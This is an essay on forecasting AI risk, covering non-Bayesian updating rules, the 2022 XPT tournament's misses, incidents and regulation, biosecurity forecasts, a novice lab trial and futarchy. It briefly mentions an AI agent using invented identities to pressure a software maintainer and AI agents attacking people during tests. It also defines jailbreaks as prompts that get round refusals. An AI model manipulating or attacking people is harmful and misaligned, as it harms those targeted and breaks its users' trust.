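Economists have proposed formal rules for such cases. Ortoleva, in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes a person who acts on one model at a time but ranks the alternatives in the background. In his terms each model is a prior, and the ranking is a "prior over priors". The person also has a threshold, a probability below which an event counts as a failure of the model. The rule runs as follows:

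1. Start with the model that has the highest weight.
2. When news arrives, check how probable it was under that model. If the probability is above the threshold, update by Bayes' rule as usual.
3. If it is below the threshold, go back to the weights and update those by Bayes' rule.
4. Adopt whichever model now has the highest weight.

In the example, the person starts with the gradual model and puts the chance of harm at 1%. With a threshold of 5%, an event that had a 2% chance fails the test. The weights move to 31% for the gradual model and 69% for the leaps model, so the person adopts the leaps model and the forecast of harm rises to 10%. With a threshold of 1%, the same event passes and the forecast stays at 1%. Someone who averaged the two models would forecast a 7.2% chance of harm in both cases.

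Ortoleva had two reasons for wanting an alternative to Bayes' rule. The rule can't be applied after an event that had a probability of zero, because it would require dividing by zero. Ortoleva also notes a good deal of evidence that people overreact to news to which they had given a small probability, though this doesn't show that they should react that way.

The standard objection is that a person who follows the rule can accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In the threshold example, the person initially gives the event a 2% chance and harm a 1% chance whether or not the event happens. A bookmaker who knows the rule offers three trades, each of which seems fair to the person at the time.

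| Trade | Event, then harm | Event, no harm | No event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event, sell for $1 a ticket that pays $100 if there is harm, with the sale cancelled if the event doesn't happen | −$99 | +$1 | $0 |
| Before the event, buy for $0.18 a ticket that pays $9 if the event happens | +$8.82 | +$8.82 | −$0.18 |
| After the event, buy for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if there is harm | +$90 | −$10 | no trade |
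| Total | −$0.18 | −$0.18 | −$0.18 |

The guaranteed loss is small, equal to the $9 change in the ticket's price multiplied by the event's 2% chance. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2010) proves more generally that people who depart from Bayes' rule only rarely, to drop a model that has failed a test, expose themselves only to small guaranteed losses.

A low probability threshold doesn't ensure that events will rarely fall below it. A year of AI news contains many events that each had a 2% chance, and any event is improbable if it is described in enough detail. For example, every model would have given a tiny chance that an AI agent would use several invented identities to pressure a software maintainer in the last week of July 2026. To apply a threshold sensibly, the forecaster has to decide in advance which kinds of event to test, such as "an AI agent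 attacks real people during a test".

There is still a case for dropping models. Bayes' rule divides weight only among the models on the list, so if all of them are wrong, a forecaster who follows it can become confident in the least bad one. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that in such cases some departures from the rule do better than the rule. Their result doesn't single out Ortoleva's version. A forecaster who can hold two models at once will usually do better to average them than to drop one, and can use the threshold as a signal to look for a model that isn't yet on the list.

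### Possibilities that nobody had imagined

Ortoleva's person already has the other model waiting. Sometimes a forecaster has never thought of the possibility at all, so it has no prior weight, not even a small one. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility comes to mind, the old ones keep their probabilities relative to one another. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the condition formally. With P for probabilities before the discovery and Q for those after it, any two old possibilities E and F must satisfy

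Q(E) / Q(F) = P(E) / P(F)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance to serious harm from people misusing AI, 4% to serious harm from AI that escapes control, and 90% to no serious harm. The forecaster then learns of a new possibility, that serious harm could arise from many AI agents interacting even though none of them misbehaves, and gives it 5%. Under the rule, the other three probabilities each shrink by a twentieth, to 5.7%, 3.8% and 85.5%, so misuse is still one and a half times as likely as loss of control.

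The rule doesn't supply the 5%, which is usually the number that matters most to someone reacting to a surprise. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule leaves the revised probabilities partly undetermined, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them.

A deeper objection is that the ratios sometimes ought to change. In the example, it's hard to see why hearing about a third route to harm should make the first two less likely. The forecaster probably arrived at 90% by subtracting the known routes from 100%, in which case the whole 5% should come out of the 90%. Bayes' rule leaves alone whatever the news doesn't affect, and Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, examine whether this caution carries over to new ideas. According to Stockholm University's *Joint Stockholm-Uppsala Seminar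 in the Philosophy of Science*, they find the ratio rule "not generally fitting" and defend a more restricted principle instead.

The example of leaked test questions in the last section illustrates the problem. Of 10,000 futures, 1,000 included a jump, and all of those produced a high test score. A forecaster who had never thought of leaks would expect 1% of the other 9,000 futures, or 90, to produce one too. After a high score, the odds of a jump would be 1,000 to 90, a probability of 92%. Then a colleague mentions that test questions sometimes leak. Nothing suggests that these did, but once the forecaster allows a 20% chance of it, the odds become 1,000 to 252. The probability of a jump falls to 80% only because the forecaster has considered a new possibility.

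A defender of the rule could reply that the forecaster's old possibilities were really "jump, no leak" and "no jump, no leak", whose odds are 800 to 72, still about 11 to 1. So whether the rule holds depends on how the old possibilities translate into the new, larger set. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws this lesson from a related group of counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. In his two-stage account, people must first revise their view of what the possibilities are before a rule like Karni and Vierø's can apply to the probabilities.

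Later work also loosens the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) combines the rule with Ortoleva's and shows that someone who is even slightly unsure of their prior may change the ratios, because a new idea can lead them to replace that prior.

An unforeseen event reveals a new possibility and, at the same time, shows that it has happened. *Unforeseen Evidence* points out that by the time anyone asks people what they now believe, they may have absorbed ordinary information along with the new idea. Even people who follow the ratio rule exactly can then appear to break it. It helps to first ask what the probabilities would have been if the idea had come up a year earlier, and then update on the event.

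All this is easier if the forecaster has allowed for surprises in advance. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that the original rule left out any belief about becoming aware of something new, and that Karni and Vierø added such beliefs later. In a forecaster's tree, the catch-all branch represents these beliefs. If the forecaster above had set aside 8% for unknown kinds of harm, they could move 5% of that to harm from interacting agents and leave the forecasts for misuse and loss of control unchanged. They would then need to reconsider the remaining 3%, because shrinking the reserve with every discovery means assuming that there are fewer left to make.

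### What the 2022 forecasts got wrong

One surprise may be bad luck, but several in the same direction suggest that something is wrong with the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is an example. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute found that participants had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

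| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" forecast, but not that it beat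 trend extrapolation.

The simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and both kinds favour methods that never predict a break. Their success is a good reason to start from the trend and to ask for a specific argument before leaving it, but it isn't evidence that trends will hold through a capability jump.

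How much the AI misses should count depends on how independent they are. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a combined likelihood about 65 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. A person who had trusted the two groups' views of AI progress equally would now favour the experts' view by 65 to 1 if the four outcomes were separate pieces of evidence, but by nearer 3 to 1 if they amount to a single piece. The right ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1, because all four outcomes had much the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Even that ratio would raise the person's confidence in the experts' view from 50% to 75%.

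The misses justify giving more weight to models in which AI capabilities advance quickly, and widening the range of outcomes on similar questions. Forecasters who still use the methods of 2022 should expect their next AI forecasts to also be too low, and raise them before the results come in. Those who have revised their view of AI since 2022 have already accounted for most of this evidence, and shouldn't correct for it twice.

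The same forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology, so the record doesn't support a general rule that technology moves faster than forecasters think. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

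The misses also don't justify raising a forecast of catastrophe by the same factor as a forecast of capabilities. Suppose someone gives fast progress a 30% chance, and puts serious harm at 10% if progress is fast and 2% if it isn't. Their overall forecast of harm is 4.4%. If the misses persuade them to double the chance of fast progress to 60%, their forecast of harm rises by about half, to 6.8%. A sceptic who puts harm at 0.5% whether or not progress is fast has no reason to change that forecast.

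The experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, but this is little evidence that they are right to worry more about extinction. FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. One view of the risk may still be more accurate than the other, but three years of short-run questions give little help in choosing between them.

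More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one. How much it would change a person's forecast of extinction would still depend on what that person thinks AGI would do.

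## What a capability jump or an incident does to regulation and risk

A surprising event can raise or lower a forecast of harm. A model that could help someone make a weapon adds to the danger, and an accident can reveal danger that nobody had noticed. But either can also frighten governments and companies into acting, which reduces the danger. Whether the event is good or bad news depends on which effect is larger, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

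### Why the same event can alarm one person and reassure another

A simple model needs three numbers: the risk if nobody responds (r), the chance of an effective response (q), and the share of the risk that such a response would remove (e). The forecast of harm is then

P(H) = r × (1 − e × q)

An incident can raise the estimated risk, r, because it shows that AI is more dangerous than people thought. It can also raise the chance of a response, q, because it scares people. In an invented example, two forecasters both think that an incident would raise the chance of a response from 20% to 50%, and that a response would remove 60% of the risk.

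| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a response, before the incident | 30% | 0.1% |
| Risk without a response, after the incident | 33% | 1% |
| Forecast before the incident | 26.4% | 0.09% |
| Forecast after the incident | 23.1% | 0.7% |

The concerned forecaster already thought AI was dangerous, so they learn little from the incident except that governments are now more likely to act, while the sceptic learns mainly that AI is more dangerous than they thought. Rosenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they asked about escalating warning shots. These would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk but, on the version of the question that people spent longest on, lower the concerned group's.

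If a political response would remove 60% of the risk, and an incident raises the chance of that response from 20% to 50%, the forecast falls as long as the incident raises the underlying risk by less than about 26%. Such a response can cut a forecast by a factor of 2.5 at most, and only if its probability rises from zero to 100%. The sceptic's estimate of the underlying risk rose tenfold, so no response of this kind could have brought their forecast back down to its earlier level.

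A response the forecaster already expected is no reason to change the forecast. Someone who assumed governments would step in after the first serious incident should become more worried if the incident happens and governments don't. A response can also make things worse. A government that sees a rival's capability jump may drop its own safety rules to catch up, in which case q falls and r rises.

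### A capability jump in virology

The most detailed estimate of how much a capability jump increases risk comes from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

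FRI asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how each of 13 possible capabilities of large language models would change the forecast if tests in the first quarter of 2026 showed that a model had it. One was matching the best team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong.

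The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years, and the risk if AI matched the top virologists at 1.5%, or one every 67 years. Several other capabilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers to the experts. For an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

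Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared AI models with five teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Conditional forecasts are meant for this situation. The experts had written down what they would believe if the condition came true, and it came true years before they expected. By their own figures, the yearly risk was now 1.5%. Their forecasts also pass the consistency check from earlier sections, since someone at 0.3% who would move to 1.5% if the condition came true can give it at most a 20% chance. Most participants expected the result after 2030, which implies a low chance of seeing it by early 2026.

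The comparison with the virologists revealed a danger that already existed, since any help o3 could give a would-be attacker was available before FRI published. A forecaster surprised by such a result should therefore ask which other capabilities nobody has tested yet.

AI had probably reached both capabilities, but it would be a mistake to apply the fivefold increase once for each, which would give 7.5%. A model that is good at troubleshooting experiments is very likely to be good at written questions too, and the experts' 1.5% already allowed for this.

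A high score on a written test is also not the same as being able to make a virus in a laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their risk estimates after a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work.

Events in 2028 will not settle who was right either. If the year passes without such an epidemic, the evidence will favour a risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.012 to 1.

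### What safeguards did to the same forecasts

FRI also asked the participants to assume a stronger capability, with AI having enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. First, AI companies would keep their best models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Second, a law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

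On these figures, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added. In the simple model, e is 68%, so the response could offset a roughly threefold increase in danger, but not quite the fivefold increase that the experts associated with the virology test.

The 1.25% is oddly low, though. The experts gave a higher risk for a high score on a troubleshooting test, which seems far less dangerous than letting half the population make live influenza. Perhaps they thought ordinary influenza unlikely to kill 100,000 people, or took the test score as a sign of much broader abilities. People may also be imprecise about probabilities this small. Still, the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% is more informative than either figure alone, because the same people answered both questions about the same scenario.

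The true effect of the safeguards could be larger than that drop. When the experts said 1.25%, they may have assumed some chance that the safeguards would exist. If they assumed a 30% chance, their forecast for a world without safeguards would be about 1.6%, because 30% × 0.4% + 70% × 1.6% is about 1.25%.

However, the 0.4% applies only once the safeguards are in place, and setting them up takes time. Suppose the risk stays at 1.25% a year until the safeguards arrive and is 0.4% a year afterwards. Over three years, the total risk is about 1.2% if they start immediately, 2.5% if they take 18 months, and 3.7% if they never come. Protection against jailbreaks also depends on companies controlling access to the models. Once people can download a model with the same capability, anyone can strip out its refusals, and most of the protection has to come from the screening of orders.

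### The response to GPT-4

The forecasts about safeguards were hypothetical, but FRI's adversarial collaboration happened to record people's reactions to a real response, which followed the release of GPT-4 in spring 2023. Three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because of that response, and Rosenberg and colleagues print their explanations.

- One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted enough to make a coordinated slowdown of AI research more likely.
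- Another went from 25% to 20% because the people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected.
- The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and now considered it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would pass rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

GPT-4 was already out when the participants gave their first forecasts, so those forecasts included whatever they had learned about AI from it. Only the political reaction was still unfolding. The study therefore measured the effect of that reaction largely without the effect of what the jump revealed about AI's dangers, so it doesn't show that a capability jump makes worried people less worried overall. Three people are also too few to say how big the effect usually is, and the third changed their mind at least partly from thinking about regulation for the first time rather than in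 response to news.

Some of the political response didn't last. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A forecaster who lowers a forecast for 2100 because of a political reaction is assuming that the reaction, or something it leads to, will still be in place when the danger comes.

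### How often disasters change the law

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why such events often don't lead to new laws. In Kingdon's account, a law becomes possible when, at the same time, people recognize a problem, somebody has a worked-out proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. A disaster meets only the first of these conditions, and rarely by itself. It is more effective when it confirms an existing worry or follows similar events.

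Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that a disaster's effect depended heavily on whether organized groups were ready to use it to press for change.

Some disasters have been followed by laws that Congress had long failed to pass. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress had failed to pass a drug safety bill since 1933, but passed it within a year of the deaths. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, having failed to agree on such a law for more than a decade. But the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 produced no comparable law on drilling safety, although regulators tightened their own rules.

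Such cases don't give a fair base rate, because people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget the ones that didn't. A fair rate needs a list of disasters compiled without knowledge of what followed. The closest thing is a 2021 study by Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues, who compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy in 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more disasters, or worse ones, were generally no more likely to improve their policies. A new technology might provoke a stronger reaction, though, because floods and earthquakes are familiar. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI or any similar technology.

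A forecaster has to estimate the chance of a law from the details. It should be higher if a bill already exists, if organized groups are pushing for it, and if the event had identifiable victims. The two 2026 incidents from the section on conditions had no clearly identifiable victims. AISI found no harm from its July test, and OpenAI's September pause followed a model reaching a public chatbot. Either might still make a law more likely as one of a series of incidents.

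### Forecasts of AI legislation in 2026

The ideal evidence would be forecasts of AI legislation from just before and just after each incident. Several platforms ran suitable questions in 2026. The last dated figure is from Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which stood at 21% on 26 July, with 820 forecasters. AISI got its first alert two days later, so this is a good "before" forecast. No forecast from after the incidents or the November midterm elections seems to be publicly reported for this question or any of the others, so it is unknown how far those events moved forecasts of AI law.

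The earlier prices show why forecasters should read such movements cautiously. On the exchange Kalshi, the chance of a law restricting products built on large language models fell from 32% on 15 March (Solflare, *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*) to 17% by early June (ClearMarket, *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*). The passing of time could explain about half of that fall. If a law had been equally likely on each remaining day, the chance would have dropped to 24% by June because less of the year was left. The rest of the fall may not mean much, since people had traded only about $7,100 on the question in total, and $31 in the last day.

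The price of a similar question on Polymarket, another exchange, fell seven points in a day in mid-May, to 23%. Orrery's *The market moved* suggests that traders might be responding to new information, but it also lists a trading volume of only $151, so one person's bet could have caused the whole drop. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reports that the price had fallen to 9% by early June.

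The one visible jump after news followed press reports on 6 May that the White House was considering an executive order to vet new AI models before release. The play-money site Manifold had its own version of the Metaculus question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. According to a trader's comment there, the market rose 12.4 points on the news, to about 31%. The trader, apparently a bot, raised its own estimate from 12% to 45%. By 9 May the market was at 26%. Because the news was about policy itself, the jump doesn't show what an incident would do. The Metaculus and Manifold questions also count executive orders, while the Kalshi and Polymarket questions require Congress to pass a bill, so the prices can't be compared directly.

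### What the midterms should have changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become "much more likely", but gave no probability. Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would set tough safety standards and require the most powerful models to be tested and approved. President Trump would still have to sign it.

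None of this should have moved the questions above much, because they all close at the end of 2026 and the new Congress doesn't sit until January. Measuring the election's effect requires a question with a later deadline. Metaculus has one about mandatory federal safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, which was at about 35% in August 2025 according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). That forecast is too old to use as a pre-election baseline.

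Chinn (2026), in *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds*, put the markets' odds of a Democratic sweep on 2 November at about 3 to 1, or roughly 75%. Learning that an event with a 75% chance has happened can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 4/3. The news that the Democrats had won both houses could therefore have raised a 35% forecast to 47% at most, and probably raised it by much less.

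The size of the victory was the real surprise. Hashim thought the Democrats might have 56 Senate seats, more than almost anyone had predicted. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over only four Republicans. The table uses invented figures to show how the margin can matter much more than the win.

| Result | Chance beforehand | Chance of a strong AI law by 2029 |
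|---|---|---|
| No sweep | 25% | 30% |
| Narrow sweep | 65% | 40% |
| Landslide | 10% | 65% |

Before the election, this forecaster gives the law a 40% chance. Hearing only that the Democrats had swept Congress would raise that to 43%, and hearing that it was a landslide would raise it to 65%.

A bill can fail in the Senate even with majority support. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, 54 senators voted for a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers, but it needed 60 votes. If Hashim's count is right, an AI bill would start from a better position.

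The election may also slow AI without any safety law. Hashim reports that voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and that Goldman Sachs warned of temporary bans that might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Those measures could reduce the danger by giving everyone more time, but they could also just move the construction to other countries.

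### Seeing a law pass and causing one to pass

A forecast of harm given regulation shows how much harm to expect if a strong law passes, but not how much good the law does. People in hospital are more likely to die soon than people at home, mainly because they are already ill. Similarly, governments are more likely to pass strict AI laws in worlds where AI has already become dangerous.

The worked tree from the section on calculation shows how large the gap is. In that tree, a capability jump makes both regulation and harm more likely. To find the effect of the law itself, suppose a coin flip decides whether it passes, so the law is equally likely with and without a jump. With the law, the risk is 10% × 4% + 90% × 1%, or 1.3%. Without it, the risk is 10% × 10% + 90% × 2%, or 2.8%.

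| | Risk of harm with the law | Risk of harm without it |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip decides | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Governments decide (law has a 50% chance after a jump, 20% otherwise) | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Governments decide (law has a 90% chance after a jump, 10% otherwise) | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The law is the same in all three rows, although in the bottom one it looks harmful.

A forecaster who knows only that a law has passed should use the row that describes how governments behave. A legislator deciding how to vote needs the top row. Someone who already knows whether the jump happened can avoid the problem by comparing the two forecasts for that case. After a jump, for example, these are 4% with the law and 10% without it.

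### The dispute about conditional markets

This problem has caused a long argument about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional prediction markets make policy decisions. For example, a trader might pay 12 cents for a contract that applies only if an AI law passes. If the law passes, the contract pays $1 if serious harm happens and nothing otherwise. If the law doesn't pass, the trader gets the 12 cents back. A second market covers the case without the law, and the government picks whichever option has the lower price.

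In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight grants that conditional market prices might be perfect conditional probabilities, but objects that governments shouldn't use them to make decisions. A government needs to know what a decision would cause, and conditional probabilities describe what to expect after observing that it was made. Dynomight's earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), argued that these markets have all the problems of observational studies unless they are designed carefully.

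An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, makes the same point with an example set just before the 2016 US election, in which a society makes the wrong choice by trusting such prices. A more recent critique, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the confusion alone would be enough to cripple futarchy.

One answer in Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, is to make some decisions at random and use prices conditional on those decisions. If traders know that their bets will count only when a coin flip decides, they can't infer anything about the state of the world from the decision, so the price reflects only the effects of the policy. This is the case in the top row of the table.

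Making many important decisions at random can lead to bad choices, so supporters of randomizing suggest doing it rarely. But if only one decision in 1,000 is random, traders get their money back 99.9% of the time and have little reason to do any research. One proposed fix is to multiply the stakes by 1,000 when the decision is random. Another is to run 1,000 markets on different questions and announce that one, chosen at random, will pay out, which also lets traders use the same money on all of them.

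Randomization is more realistic for smaller choices, such as which companies an inspector visits first, than for whether to pass an AI safety law, which Congress will not decide at random. Randomizing the order of inspections could provide evidence about whether they work.

Defenders of futarchy also argue that prices can measure effects inaccurately as long as the better policy gets the better price. It often does, as the law does in the middle row of the table. But in the bottom row the ranking is reversed, and nobody can tell from the two prices alone which case they are in. The problem shrinks if traders know everything the decision-makers know, because the decision then reveals nothing new. With AI, traders may not know that much, since companies and intelligence agencies could know about a jump before the public does.

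A forecaster without a market can ask the causal question directly by estimating how likely harm would be if a coin flip had imposed this law. Nobody can score the answer, because only one of the two worlds, with the law or without it, will exist. Holding the circumstances fixed helps. FRI did this by having experts assume that half of non-experts could make influenza, then asking about safeguards. With the danger already specified, a safeguard is much weaker evidence that something has gone wrong. The drop in the experts' forecast from 1.25% to 0.4% is therefore closer to an estimate of the safeguards' effect than a forecast of harm conditioned only on regulation would be.

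The reason a law passed also matters for the update. Hashim thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes in the midterms. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027 mainly because of that election, its passage is only weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous, almost as if a coin flip had decided it. In the original tree, the forecast of harm would then fall from 2.3% to nearly 1.3%. If Congress passes the same law in the weeks after a frightening capability jump, the forecast should be 4%, lower than without the law but higher than before the jump.

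## Whether forecasters move as far as they said they would

The calculations so far assume that people who write down a conditional forecast will adopt it when the condition comes true. Researchers can check this by asking the same people twice. Before the event, each person forecasts the ultimate question and says what their forecast would be if the event happened. After the event, each person answers the same question again, with its wording unchanged, and the researchers divide the actual change by the planned change. Someone who started at 10%, planned to go to 25% and went to 16% has made 40% of the planned move.

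For small probabilities, the share of the planned move that a forecaster made depends on the scale. Suppose a forecaster at 0.3% planned to move to 1.5% but moved only to 0.5%. That is a sixth of the planned move in percentage points, but about a third on a logarithmic scale, which measures how many times larger the forecast became. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the answers.

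This test measures whether people update as they planned, which doesn't show that the plan was good. Other news can also change their forecasts between the two surveys, so the second should follow the event quickly. Completed tests are rare. The adversarial collaboration collected many suitable forecasts about AI in 2023, but most of its conditions run until 2030. The closest finished case is about AI and biology.

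### The Active Site trial

Luca Righetti writes in a METR post (2026) that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That left open whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work, so Righetti and the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in full.

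The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants knew what they had to achieve, but nobody taught them how. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

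The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, using figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and from the paper.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
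| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The top row compares four successes in the AI group with five in the internet group, so two more in the AI group would have reversed the result. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

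The trial is therefore strong evidence that novices rarely complete this work in eight weeks, but weaker evidence that AI doesn't help them. When we use the success rate that best fits the data under each hypothesis, the result for the core tasks is only about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the chance of success.

### How 65 forecasters reacted

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

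| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed. If 27% of the AI group had completed the tasks, as they forecast, that would have been about 21 people, but only four did. They may have been less wrong about how much AI helps. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's range of uncertainty.

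FRI also asked for the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

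Such a small change can be a reasonable response to a large surprise, because the trial concerned only one route to an outbreak. Suppose a forecaster thinks that novices using AI account for 30% of the risk, and halves that part after the trial. The total should fall by only 15%, from 0.3% to about 0.26%. Someone who worries mainly about laboratory accidents or trained scientists has good reason not to change their forecast at all. Consistent with this reasoning, FRI found that participants lowered their forecasts that novices could make a virus notably more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

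The nine who raised their forecasts may not have misread the trial either, because they had also seen other participants' answers. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and by the second they had moved closer together. Someone who had forecast 0.005% might find the trial reassuring and still raise their forecast on learning that the typical answer was 0.3%. The change in the median therefore reflects the trial, other participants' answers and three months of other news.

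The size of a person's surprise doesn't seem to have mattered much. Six of the 15 people whose predictions about the trial were most accurate lowered their outbreak forecast, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. If people had been correcting their own errors, the more accurate group should have lowered their forecasts less often. But 15 is a small group, and some of them had probably expected too much of AI as well.

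### Comparing the change with the plan

The first survey was partly meant to record in advance how forecasts of an outbreak would depend on the trial's result. FRI reports a median forecast of 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, and 1.3% if 50% did. FRI doesn't say in its summary which of the two surveys these medians come from, so any comparison with how people later changed their forecasts is provisional.

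If the conditional forecasts come from the first survey, forecasters said they would be at 0.3% after a result very close to the real one, and the median forecaster went to 0.2%, so people moved slightly further than they had said they would. The extra tenth of a point may mean nothing, because a median this small can easily shift from one round number to the next when a few people in the middle change their answers.

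The unconditional forecast made before the results is harder to explain. It was 0.3%, no higher than the forecast for a trial in which hardly anyone succeeded. An unconditional forecast should be an average over the possible results, so it should have been well above the forecast for the most reassuring one. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and a straight line between the two conditional forecasts gives a risk of about 0.8% at that success rate. On this reading, the conditional forecasts implied a fall of more than half, from 0.8% to 0.3%, but people reported a fall of a third.

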